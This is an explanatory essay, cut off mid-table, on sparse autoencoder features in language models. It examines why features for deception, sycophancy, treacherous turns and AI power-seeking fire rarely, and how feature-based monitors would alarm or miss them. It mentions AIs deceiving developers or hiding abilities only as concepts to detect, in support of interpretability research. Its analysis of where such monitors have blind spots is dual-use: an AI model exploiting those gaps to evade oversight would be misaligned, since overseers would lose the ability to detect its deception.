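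A feature can have a specific label and still fire on a large share of tokens. Suppose a feature labelled "climate change" were active on half of all tokens. Even if 1% of the tokens were about climate change and the feature caught all of them, only 2% of its activations would be on the subject. So it's worth checking the firing rate before trusting a label. If a feature labelled "deception" were active on a fifth of all tokens in ordinary text, the obvious conclusion would be that the label is wrong, because a fifth of ordinary text is unlikely to be deceptive. The feature might still be useful if it activated much more strongly on deceptive text, but checking only whether it was active would reveal almost nothing.

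Very frequent features account for a large part of the average number of active features per token. One feature active on half of all tokens adds as much to that average as 1,700 features that each activate on 1 in 3,400 tokens.

### Rates for deception, secrecy and sycophancy

The text of "Scaling Monosemanticity" (Templeton et al.) gives no firing rate for any of the safety-relevant features. For open models such as Gemma and Llama, readers can look up the activation density of individual features on Neuronpedia. A fair comparison of firing rates would have to state the text used to measure each one, the activation threshold and the dictionary size.

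Without measured rates, the averages give a rough sense of scale. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, an average feature from the 1M dictionary, which includes the one for sycophantic praise, would be active on at most about 29 tokens. An average feature from the 34M dictionary, which includes the ones for treacherous turns and for biding time, would be active on at most two or three. The actual numbers for these safety-relevant features could easily be ten times higher or lower. Betrayal and flattery are common subjects in fiction, so a feature for either would probably activate more often than one for AI that can reprogram itself.

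Even if each feature is rare, a monitor that watches many of them may raise alarms often. If it watched all 90 features in the study's appendix, each was active on 1 in 39,000 tokens, and no two were ever active on the same token, then one of them would be active on about 1 token in 430, or an average of more than twice per 1,000-token conversation. Some of the 90 are from the 1M dictionary and may well be active more often. Whether monitoring is practical also depends on how many features the monitor includes, how strong an activation has to be before it counts, and how often the alarms are right.

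How often a feature activates also depends on whether one counts tokens or conversations. A feature can stay active for a whole passage once its subject has come up. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and a feature for the desire to be alone was active from the word "alone" onwards. If a feature activates in runs of 20 tokens, a rate of 1 in 39,000 tokens means one run in every 780,000 tokens. A monitor would then flag far fewer conversations than if the same activations were scattered at random.

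### What a sample of 10 million tokens can miss

The rarest features create a different problem, because they may not activate even once in the 10-million-token test and then count as dead. If activations are independent of one another, a feature with a rate of *r* stays silent through a sample of *N* tokens with probability

$$(1 - r)^N \approx e^{-rN}$$

For a sample of 10 million tokens this gives:

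| True rate | Expected activations | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 39,000 | 256 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

The test is very reliable for features that activate at anywhere near the average rate, but nearly useless for those that activate once in 100 million tokens. If a feature doesn't activate in the sample, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1 in 3.3 million. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100-million feature activate would require a sample of about 300 million tokens.

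The 34M dictionary has about 22 million features that count as dead. Many of them may never activate, since training often leaves features unused, but the test can't distinguish these from features that activate very rarely. The average number of active features per token can't distinguish them either. If each of the 22 million activated on one token in 100 million, together they would add only about 0.2 to an average that may be close to 300.

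Activations are not independent, and the test is weaker when they come in runs. Suppose a feature activates on 1 in 10 million tokens, always in runs of 20. It has one run per 200 million tokens on average, so a sample of 10 million tokens of continuous text would miss it about 95% of the time, compared with 37% if activations were independent. Taking a few tokens from each of many texts reduces this problem. Bricken and colleagues took ten tokens from each text to collect the 100 million tokens behind their feature pages.

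Researchers can check whether any of the "dead" features respond to a particular subject, such as an AI hiding its abilities from its developers, by collecting or writing a few thousand passages about it and running the dictionary on them. This takes less work than using a bigger random sample. It wouldn't give a firing rate for ordinary text, but a feature that activated on those passages would clearly not be dead.

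## Do they appear only in very large dictionaries?

A dictionary doesn't need tens of millions of features to include some about deception or power-seeking. The smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries already has features for secrecy, flattery and betrayal. Some of the best-known safety-relevant features, such as those for treacherous turns and biding time, come from the largest. Size probably matters for narrower subjects.

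### Counting the list by dictionary

Every feature in the study by Templeton and colleagues has an identifier such as 34M/29589962, and the part before the slash gives the dictionary. The study doesn't add these up, but a count of the identifiers in its appendix gives these totals:

| Heading in the appendix | From the 1M dictionary | From the 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and misinformation | 1 | 13 |
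| Software exploits | 2 | 1 |
| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 0 | 6 |
| Power-seeking | 5 | 2 |
| Dangers of AI | 0 | 11 |
| Dangerous or criminal behaviour | 4 | 7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 2 | 12 |
| Deception and social manipulation | 1 | 9 |
| Situational awareness | 5 | 0 |
| Representations of self | 0 | 6 |
| Politics | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 68 |

About three-quarters of the features come from the largest dictionary, including 20 of the 21 for deception and the dangers of AI. But 10 of the 12 features for power-seeking and situational awareness come from the smallest, the 1M dictionary. One of its five power-seeking features doesn't fit that heading, since it responds to drug-related harm, credit card theft and sexual exploitation. The other four include one for villainous plots to take over the world and one for betrayal.

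The main text of the study describes several more features from the 1M dictionary, including those for secrecy, sycophantic praise, internal conflict, and openness and honesty. The steering experiments on lying, flattery and the forgotten word used these features, so the experiments closest to actual deception by Claude didn't need the largest dictionary.

### Where the researchers looked

We can't tell from this list, because what is on it depends on where the researchers looked as well as on what the dictionaries contain. The clearest sign of this is that none of the 90 features comes from the 4M dictionary. That dictionary has features for Abraham Lincoln and Albert Einstein, and it would be very strange if it had none for terrorism or betrayal when a dictionary a quarter of its size has both. Presumably the researchers didn't search it for these subjects, or didn't list what they found.

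The same may be true of the eleven features on the dangers of AI. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, one of the features that activated was for self-aware AI that escapes human control. That feature is in the 1M dictionary. The appendix doesn't list it among the eleven, although they include similar features for malicious self-aware AI and for an AI that achieves sentience and revolts. All twelve features that the researchers report from their questions to Claude come from the 1M dictionary, while all six under "Representations of self" in the appendix come from the 34M dictionary. The researchers probably used different dictionaries for the two searches.

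A fair test would run the same prompts through all three dictionaries and apply the same standard to the features that activate. Templeton and colleagues say that one or a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find a feature, so this test should take little work. They don't report one for deception or any other safety-relevant topic.

Even a matched search would need a correction for size, because a dictionary with 32 times as many features has 32 times as many chances to match a concept by accident. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, compares features with concepts that people marked in photographs. It corrects for accidental matches by subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary. With this correction, larger dictionaries didn't always score higher. In one set of tests, one type of dictionary scored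 best with 512 features and worse with more, while another kept improving up to 2,048.

### Elements, cities, animals and foods

Templeton and colleagues ran a matched comparison of the three dictionaries, but for names rather than safety-relevant subjects. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude a prompt that mentioned it and noted the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude labeled each of these features, and a person judged whether any label identified the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responds to.

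The standard was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, a label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one with "especially" instead would just pass.

The researchers estimated how common each concept is by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for the concept's name with a space on either side. Claude's own training data was also very similar, so they can't tell which of the two datasets matters. They chose single-word names with few other meanings, but some errors remain. For instance, a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

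Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a feature, and those that rarely appear did not. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a feature was about the same in each category.

The chance that a concept has its own feature follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of the concept's frequency. It is close to zero for very rare concepts and close to one for common ones. Each dictionary has its own curve, but the three curves roughly overlapped once the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features. If *f* is the concept's frequency and *A* is the number of live features, then

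$$P(\text{own feature}) \approx S(\log (f A))$$

where *S* is the same S-shaped function for all three dictionaries. It reaches 50% when *fA* is slightly below 1. In other words, a concept has an even chance of its own feature when its frequency is slightly below 1/*A*:

| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million tokens |
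| 4M | 2.73 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34M | 11.7 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |
| A hypothetical larger one | 1 billion | slightly below 1 in 1 billion |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens probably won't have its own feature in the 1M dictionary, may have one in the 4M dictionary, and probably will have one in the 34M dictionary. The 34M dictionary has 32 times as many features as the 1M dictionary, but the frequency a concept typically needs to get its own feature is only 11 times lower, because so many of the larger dictionary's features are dead.

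The last row is an example from Templeton and colleagues, who expect that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. That is 85 times as many live features as the 34M dictionary has. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the total would be nearly 3 billion. The researchers add that if an autoencoder needs a certain number of examples to learn a concept, the training text needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

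The count of live features in the largest dictionary may be too low, because the 10-million-token test would miss about 43% of features that activate only once in 12 million tokens.

### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why an autoencoder would learn concepts in order of frequency. Suppose concept *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens and is always equally strong when present. Without a feature for it, the autoencoder has a loss of 1 each time the concept occurs. With one feature, it can rebuild the concept perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

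$$p_i\,(1 - \lambda)$$

which is largest for the most common concepts. An autoencoder with *N* features does best by using them for the *N* most common concepts, and a larger one adds rarer concepts in order.

This could also explain why the threshold is near 1/*A*. If concepts follow Zipf's law, the *n*th most common one has a frequency of *c*/*n* for some constant *c*. A dictionary with *A* live features would then cover the *A* most common concepts, the rarest of which has a frequency of *c*/*A*. The measured threshold would mean that *c* is slightly below 1.

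The model also shows how the rule might fail in very large dictionaries, because some concepts may need more than one direction. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle, extra features kept lowering the loss a little, with each feature covering a shorter arc. If a common concept has a shape like this, an autoencoder may lower its loss more by giving that concept another feature than by learning a new, rare concept.

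To see how bad this could get, suppose the frequency of the *n*th most common concept is proportional to $n^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with *k* features is $k^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of *N* features covers grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.25, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about seven times as many concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single concept of this kind took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

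They don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra features early on, so the problem may not arise in practice. The results for Claude are also mildly reassuring, since the threshold kept pace with the number of live features across all three dictionaries. But a billion features is far more than Templeton and colleagues tested.

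### What a missing feature means

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary. They suggest that larger dictionaries might extract the missing features.

A model can contain information about something for which the dictionary has no separate feature. Combinations of other features may capture some of that information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. A dictionary might similarly represent an AI that deceives people with one feature for deception and another for AI, and have no feature for the two together. A search for a single feature would then find nothing, even though the dictionary had captured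 the information.

Sometimes a whole subject seems to be missing from a smaller dictionary. In the 4M and 34M dictionaries, the features with directions similar to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include a group for earthquakes. The 1M dictionary has no counterpart near the bridge feature, and none of its nearest features seems related. It may still have an earthquake feature elsewhere, because the comparison covers only the area around the bridge feature. Earthquakes are probably common enough in text that the frequency rule would predict one.

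*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more systematic way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. The method adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checks whether the smaller one then reconstructs the model's activity better. If it does, the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice.

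They applied this to eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768. To save computation, they sorted most features by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller dictionary. The larger dictionaries contained new features, finer versions of old ones (the result of feature splitting), and features that combine several simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

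The same test could show whether the treacherous-turns feature in Claude's 34M dictionary is new or a narrower version of the betrayal feature in the 1M dictionary. A narrower version seems quite plausible, because the texts that activate the treacherous-turns feature most strongly are about people and companies that break their word once they have what they want.

### Concepts without a name to count

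The frequency rule comes from concepts with a single unambiguous name, which deception lacks. A search for the word "deception" would miss a story about a man who falsely tells his wife he was at the office. It would also find many texts, such as book reviews and dictionary entries, in which nobody deceives anyone.

The answer also depends on how finely the model divides a subject into concepts. Suppose there are six common words for deceiving someone, such as "tricked", "fooled" and "misled", and each occurs once in 3 million tokens. Each word on its own would be below the threshold for the 1M dictionary. But if the model treats them as one concept, that concept occurs once in 500,000 tokens, and the 1M dictionary would be more likely than not to have a feature for it.

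If the rule carries over, even the 1M dictionary should have features for lying and betrayal in general, which are very common in fiction and news. Narrower kinds of deception should appear only in larger dictionaries. The published features fit this loosely. The 1M dictionary has features for betrayal and for things that seem benign but are dangerous underneath, while the 34M dictionary has one for getting close to someone with an ulterior motive. However, the 34M dictionary also has the most general feature on the list, for people fooling, tricking or deceiving others. The rule would predict a similar feature in the 1M dictionary, but the researchers may not have looked for one there.

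The subject that matters most for safety, AIs that deceive their developers, is much narrower. If ordinary text discussed it once in 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need about 100 million live features to have an even chance of containing one specific to it. The largest Claude dictionary has less than an eighth that many. This frequency is hypothetical, and a realistic estimate would have to cover science fiction and news as well as research papers.

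The researchers' method would also be harder to apply to deception. A prompt about Feynman can end with his name, so it is obvious which token to check, but a lie may only become apparent over several sentences. Whoever judges the labels would also have to decide whether "ulterior motives" counts as deception, which is less clear than whether a label names a chemical element.

Some evidence suggests that frequency also matters for concepts without a name. The image study mentioned above used photographs of birds that people had annotated for details such as the colour of their underparts. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the autoencoder didn't learn a feature for them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* attributes this to the concept's rarity. Purple underparts have to be recognised in a picture rather than matched to a word,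 so the result suggests that the effect isn't limited to names, although recognising a colour is much simpler than recognising a lie.

### Smaller dictionaries for open models

Even the 1M dictionary is large compared with most that outside researchers use. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. They also list the sizes of other published dictionaries, which start at 16,000 features for Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Claude's 1M dictionary is therefore about 8 times the size of the larger Llama Scope dictionaries and about 64 times the size of the smallest in Gemma Scope.

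If the frequency rule applied to these models too, the threshold for a dictionary with 16,000 live features would be about 1 in 16,000 tokens, or about six occurrences in a novel of 100,000 tokens. Lying may well be that common in novels, but it is probably less common in a mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers. With 128,000 live features, about one occurrence per novel would be enough, so a general feature for lying seems likely.

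*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists features from dictionaries for open models, with labels including "deception and perception", "confidentiality and secrecy" and "secret". Transcoders are a variant of sparse autoencoders that predict the output of one part of a layer from that part's input. The feature numbers go above 155,000, so at least some of these dictionaries are larger than those in Llama Scope. Several labels are single words, such as "reveal" and "disclosure", and these features may respond to the words themselves rather than to people hiding something.

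*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports steering experiments with more than 100 hand-selected features in a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Some of these features have automated labels about deception, such as "tactical deception". *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects features for sycophancy from dictionaries for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, based on the features' descriptions. This shows that features with such descriptions exist, but not that they track sycophancy.

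A dictionary may also contain information about a behavior without having a dedicated feature for it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studies sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and 9B using pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, generated in part by adding a false belief to the user's question. It trains a linear probe on the strengths of many Gemma Scope features at once, so it doesn't depend on any one feature for sycophancy.

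*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes for detecting lies in Gemma 2 27B. Some probes used the model's raw activity, and others used the feature strengths from a dictionary. The feature-based probes generally did equally well or slightly worse, although some did better in a setting the study calls harm pressure. This suggests that the dictionary kept most of the information about lying that the probes could use, but it doesn't show that any single feature represented lying.

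These results are weak evidence about the effect of dictionary size alone, because the models also differ. A model as small as Gemma 2 2B may have no distinct concept of feigned loyalty, for example, in which case even a dictionary with a billion features wouldn't contain a feature for it.

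## Does their rarity reflect rarity in the data?

Few texts are about someone who pretends to be loyal while planning a betrayal, and fewer are about an AI that does so. That alone might explain why safety-relevant features rarely activate, because a feature that matches its concept activates only where the concept occurs. A rarely active feature also does little to reduce a sparse autoencoder's training loss, so the rarest concepts may get no feature.

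### Where a limited number of features goes

The more often a concept occurs, the more its feature lowers the average loss, as in the simple model by Michaud and colleagues. If the concept occurs on a share *p* of tokens and its feature lowers the loss by *g* each time, the average loss falls by *p* × *g*. When the number of features is limited, they go first to the concepts with the largest *p* × *g*.

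Zipf's law gives a feel for the numbers. If the *n*th most common concept occurs on 1 in *n* tokens and *g* is 1 for every concept, the total saving per token from *A* live features is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{A} \approx \ln A + 0.58$$

This comes to 14.4 for the 1.03 million live features in Claude's 1M dictionary and 16.9 for the 11.7 million in its 34M dictionary. The additional 10.7 million features together save a sixth as much as the first million, or about a sixtieth as much per feature.

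Suppose that betrayal occurs on 1 in 100,000 tokens and an AI betraying its developers on 1 in 100 million, and that a feature for either reduces the loss by 1 per occurrence. The AI feature would then reduce the average loss by a thousandth as much as the general one. Even a second betrayal feature that reduced the loss by only 0.01 per occurrence would reduce the average ten times as much as the AI feature. So a dictionary could fill up with features for different kinds of human betrayal before it had one for betrayal by an AI.

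The sketch leaves out variation in *g*. A rare concept that changes the model's activity a lot can be worth more than a common one that barely changes it. The sketch also assumes that concepts follow Zipf's law, which is plausible but unproven.

### What the model has read and what the autoencoder has read

A concept has one frequency in the language model's training data and another in the data used to train the autoencoder to reconstruct the model's activity. The first affects whether the model represents the concept at all. The two datasets for Claude 3 Sonnet were so similar that the study couldn't separate their effects.

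Training the autoencoder on more text may be enough to find a missing feature if the model knows the concept and the autoencoder has seen too few examples of it, but it can't help if the model never learned the concept.

The dictionaries' training text left out the dialogue format in which Anthropic trained Claude as an assistant, so the two datasets did differ for conversations. Templeton and colleagues list this among the "superficial" limitations of their work and say they would like to use more representative data in future. The omission may be more serious for features about an assistant's own conduct. Claude might often represent something like "this user is wrong, and I am about to agree anyway", but ordinary documents rarely contain that situation, so training a dictionary on them would do little to produce a feature for it. The dictionary would instead learn a feature for the nearest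 thing in documents, such as courtiers praising an emperor.

Some features learned from documents also matter in conversations. When researchers set the feature for dialogue and assistants to minus two times its maximum and asked Claude who it was, it said it was a person who was there to help. But documents contain many interviews and scripts, so the autoencoder had plenty of examples from which to learn this feature.

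### Chat text against web text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an autoencoder's training data using a safety-relevant behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. They trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One was trained on The Pile, which is mostly documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers also put the Pile texts into Qwen's chat format, so the two datasets differed in content but not format.

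The test was how many features it takes to rebuild the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had identified earlier. This direction is the average difference between the model's activity at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to rebuild it better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

That chat feature activates at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction seems to respond to harm in general, and often activates on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers removed each feature's direction from the model's activity on 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

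Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are much rarer in The Pile than text that mentions harm, so a dictionary of this size can't afford a feature for them. This is the Zipf argument again, and the share of variance that each dictionary explains fits it:

| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

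Each dictionary does about six percentage points better than the other on the kind of text it was trained on. Training on chat data improved the features for chats but made them worse for everything else.

The researchers also trained two dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, before its training as an assistant. The one trained on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the dictionary trained on the chat model with Pile data. In this comparison, the dictionary's training data mattered more than the model's assistant training. This doesn't quite isolate the effect of the model's own training data, because a base model may already have been trained on many conversations and refusals.

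This evidence comes from one small model with one dictionary per dataset, and which features a dictionary learns depends heavily on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. When the dictionaries had 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of them. Kissane and colleagues used the older ReLU type, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable, and several of Kissane and colleagues' measures agree. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 32 features to one, but repeat runs would make the result much stronger.

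Claude's general harm feature, which seems to help it refuse, activates on texts about many kinds of harm, so it looks more like Qwen's Pile feature than Qwen's chat feature. A dictionary trained on Claude's conversations might well contain a feature more specific to refusing.

### Adding text on one topic

Anthropic has tried a similar remedy on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), even the 34M dictionary contained few features specific to bioweapons. The published list includes several features about biological weapons, but their descriptions mostly concern the weapons as a threat or a subject of discussion. The researchers wanted features that could predict whether a prompt about biology was harmful, and the most relevant ones they found were about materials for making items such as bombs and recreational drugs.

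The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the autoencoder's training data. Afterwards, the most useful feature for predicting harmful prompts was about modifying pathogens, and another important one was about dispersing viral particles. The language model hadn't changed, so presumably Claude already distinguished these subjects and the original dictionary had seen too few examples of them. The note doesn't give feature counts or the amount of text added. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

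*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a follow-up by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, trained classifiers on feature strengths to separate harmful biology prompts from harmless ones. Training the dictionaries on extra biology text, which was synthetic, improved results on every test set except one called "human". The other test sets were also synthetic, so the extra text apparently didn't help with prompts written by people. For models trained with user and assistant labels, the classifiers did better when the training texts for the dictionary and the classifier also had those labels.

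Synthetic text also has its own stylistic patterns. In three of the synthetic sets, a feature for academic formatting instructions was active in 10–15% of the examples, most of them harmless, and the classifiers learned to treat such instructions as a sign of harmlessness. When the researchers appended formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. Generating thousands of stories about scheming AIs to fill a gap in a dictionary could similarly produce features for the style of those stories.

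In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) looked for real text instead. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million related tokens from OpenWebText. They then continued training an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B on this text. For comparison, they continued training the same dictionary on OpenWebText as a whole.

To see which dictionary covered more of the rare concepts, researchers listed the ten next tokens that each feature makes most likely, then checked which tokens from physics papers appeared on these lists. The specialised dictionary covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. An experiment with toxic text gave similar results. Token lists are a crude measure of concepts, because a feature that makes the word "boson" more likely may not represent the concept of a boson.

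Another of their experiments tested whether the extra features are useful. A classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers switched off the features behind this reliance and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy for the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones, which were trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using five sample biographies. The specialised dictionaries also had 908 active features, compared with 602 in the general ones. But retraining the classifier brought the two accuracies to 89.5% and 89.0%, almost eliminating the difference.

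When the dictionaries were cut from 32,768 features to 4,096, worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6% with the general version. Specialised training raised it to 78.8% at the smaller size, slightly better than the full-sized general dictionaries, so for a narrow purpose the right data made up for the eightfold reduction.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss, because rare concepts lose out only when training minimises an average. For a batch of *N* items with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, they minimise

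$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right)$$

When *t* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For losses of 1 and 3, it rises from 2 towards 3. In a tiny model trained on simple stories, a very large *t* reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly increased the average error. The researcher's choice of *t* therefore affects how much a concept's rarity counts against it.

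Dictionaries can also be specialised for a whole field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same sizes, and had features for subjects such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to rethink general-purpose dictionaries. However, about 94% of their examples came from one collection of exam questions, and all had the same format. Such text has fewer patterns to learn than clinical notes or conversations with patients, so part of the gain may come from its repetitiveness.

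### The price of waiting for rare concepts

Without extra text on a topic, an autoencoder must be trained on enough ordinary text for the concept to turn up by itself. Nobody knows how many examples it needs, but if it needs 1,000, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a trillion tokens of training text. That is 25 times the 40 billion tokens used for the GPT-4 dictionary, in which such a concept would appear only about 40 times.

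The dictionary has to grow as well, since a concept's threshold frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps. If the training text grows in proportion to the features, finding a concept ten times rarer takes about 100 times as much compute. Going from 11.7 million live features to a billion would take 85 times the features and 85 times the text, or over 7,000 times the compute. Templeton and colleagues think that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude.

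Text on the topic is far cheaper. If the concept occurs once per 1,000 tokens there, a million tokens contain 1,000 examples. The concept must also be common enough in the overall mix to earn a feature. When a fraction *m* of the training text is about the topic, the concept's frequency in the mix is

$$f_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,f_{\text{ordinary}} + m\,f_{\text{topic}}$$

If $f_{\text{topic}}$ is 1 in 1,000 and *m* is 0.1%, the concept's frequency is about 1 in a million, close to the threshold for the 1M dictionary.

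Oversampling requires someone to choose the topic in advance, so it adds no text about dangers nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts nobody has specified, while simpler methods often do better when the concept is known. Oversampling gives up only part of that advantage, because the Anthropic researchers chose bioweapons as the topic but didn't ask for a feature about modifying pathogens.

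Experiments by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that a dictionary's overall quality doesn't show whether it has seen enough data. They trained four types of dictionary for three language models on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 or 50 million it was generally very close. The features needed much more data to stabilize. For one type of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

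The Zipf sketch would predict something like this, since common concepts account for most of the saving and even a small sample contains plenty of them. But not every unmatched feature is evidence of too little data. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% overlap between dictionaries trained on identical data, so a 29% match may be close to the best one can expect, although their models and dictionaries were different.

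Ghosh and colleagues also tried to make the data more varied without naming a topic, by choosing activity as different as possible from what they had already selected. Compared with random sampling, this made reconstruction worse but improved the scores of automated labels in 79% of comparisons. However, features that are easier to describe don't necessarily represent rarer concepts.

### How often the model uses a concept

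Training a sparse autoencoder on more text about a topic gives its dictionary more features for that topic, even when the language model stays the same. So finding only one feature for a concept, or none, is weak evidence that the model rarely uses the concept. Likewise, twenty new features for bioweapons wouldn't mean that Claude represents bioweapons more often than before.

Firing rates have the same problem if researchers measure them on the training mix. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 in 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1 in 1,000 tokens of text on its topic. If 1% of the mix is about the topic, a perfect feature for the concept activates on about 1 in 100,000 tokens of the mix. That is 1,000 times its rate on ordinary text, even though the model and the feature are the same.

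Neither rate shows how often the model uses the concept in deployment. In nearly every conversation, an assistant might represent what the user wants to hear, even if web pages rarely discuss the subject. To measure this, researchers would have to run the dictionary on the model's own conversations, and preferably use a dictionary whose training data included conversations.

None of these experiments varied how often a concept appeared in the language model's training data while keeping everything else the same. That would require training two models on text that differed only in, for example, the number of stories about treachery, and then training dictionaries for both on identical text. The experiments also didn't involve deception or flattery. Muhamed and colleagues mention detecting deception as a possible use for specialised dictionaries, but their tests covered physics, toxic text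 and gender bias. Extra text would probably produce more features for deception too, since it did so for these varied subjects, but the evidence so far is by analogy.

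## Does the method itself make these features rare?

The method is part of the reason these features are rare. A concept can be common in the text and in the model's activations while the dictionary has only rarely active features for it, or none. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately with only a few features active at a time, and one feature that covers every instance of deception is often not the most efficient way to do that.

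### One concept, eleven features

Feature splitting is the simplest case. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in Claude's 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. Suppose San Francisco comes up on 1 in 10,000 tokens. With the same model and text, a single feature could activate on all of those tokens, but if eleven features divided them equally, each would activate on only 1 in 110,000.

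Splitting a concept across several features does little harm as long as someone can find them all. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give an example from Gemma Scope, where one feature responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another to those that start with a capital "L". To detect splitting, they fit a classifier to the best single feature for a concept, then to the best two, and so on. If the extra feature clearly improves the score, the concept is probably split. A monitor can then track all the concept's features together, and its alarm rate will be close to the concept's real frequency.

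### Why the sparsity penalty rewards gaps

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature stays in the dictionary and looks normal, but it doesn't activate on some of the text it should respond to, because a narrower feature activates there instead.

Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty encourages this whenever one concept always comes with another. To put their proof in terms of deception, take two directions of length one at right angles to each other: *u* for deceiving someone, and *v* for whatever is special about scams. A token about a scam has the activity *u* + *v*, because every scam is also a deception. A token about any other deception has the activity *u*. The dictionary has one feature for deception and one for scams, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the general feature's work the scam feature takes over:

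| Feature | Encoder weights | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | $u - \delta v$ | $u$ |
| Scam | $v$ | $v + \delta u$ |

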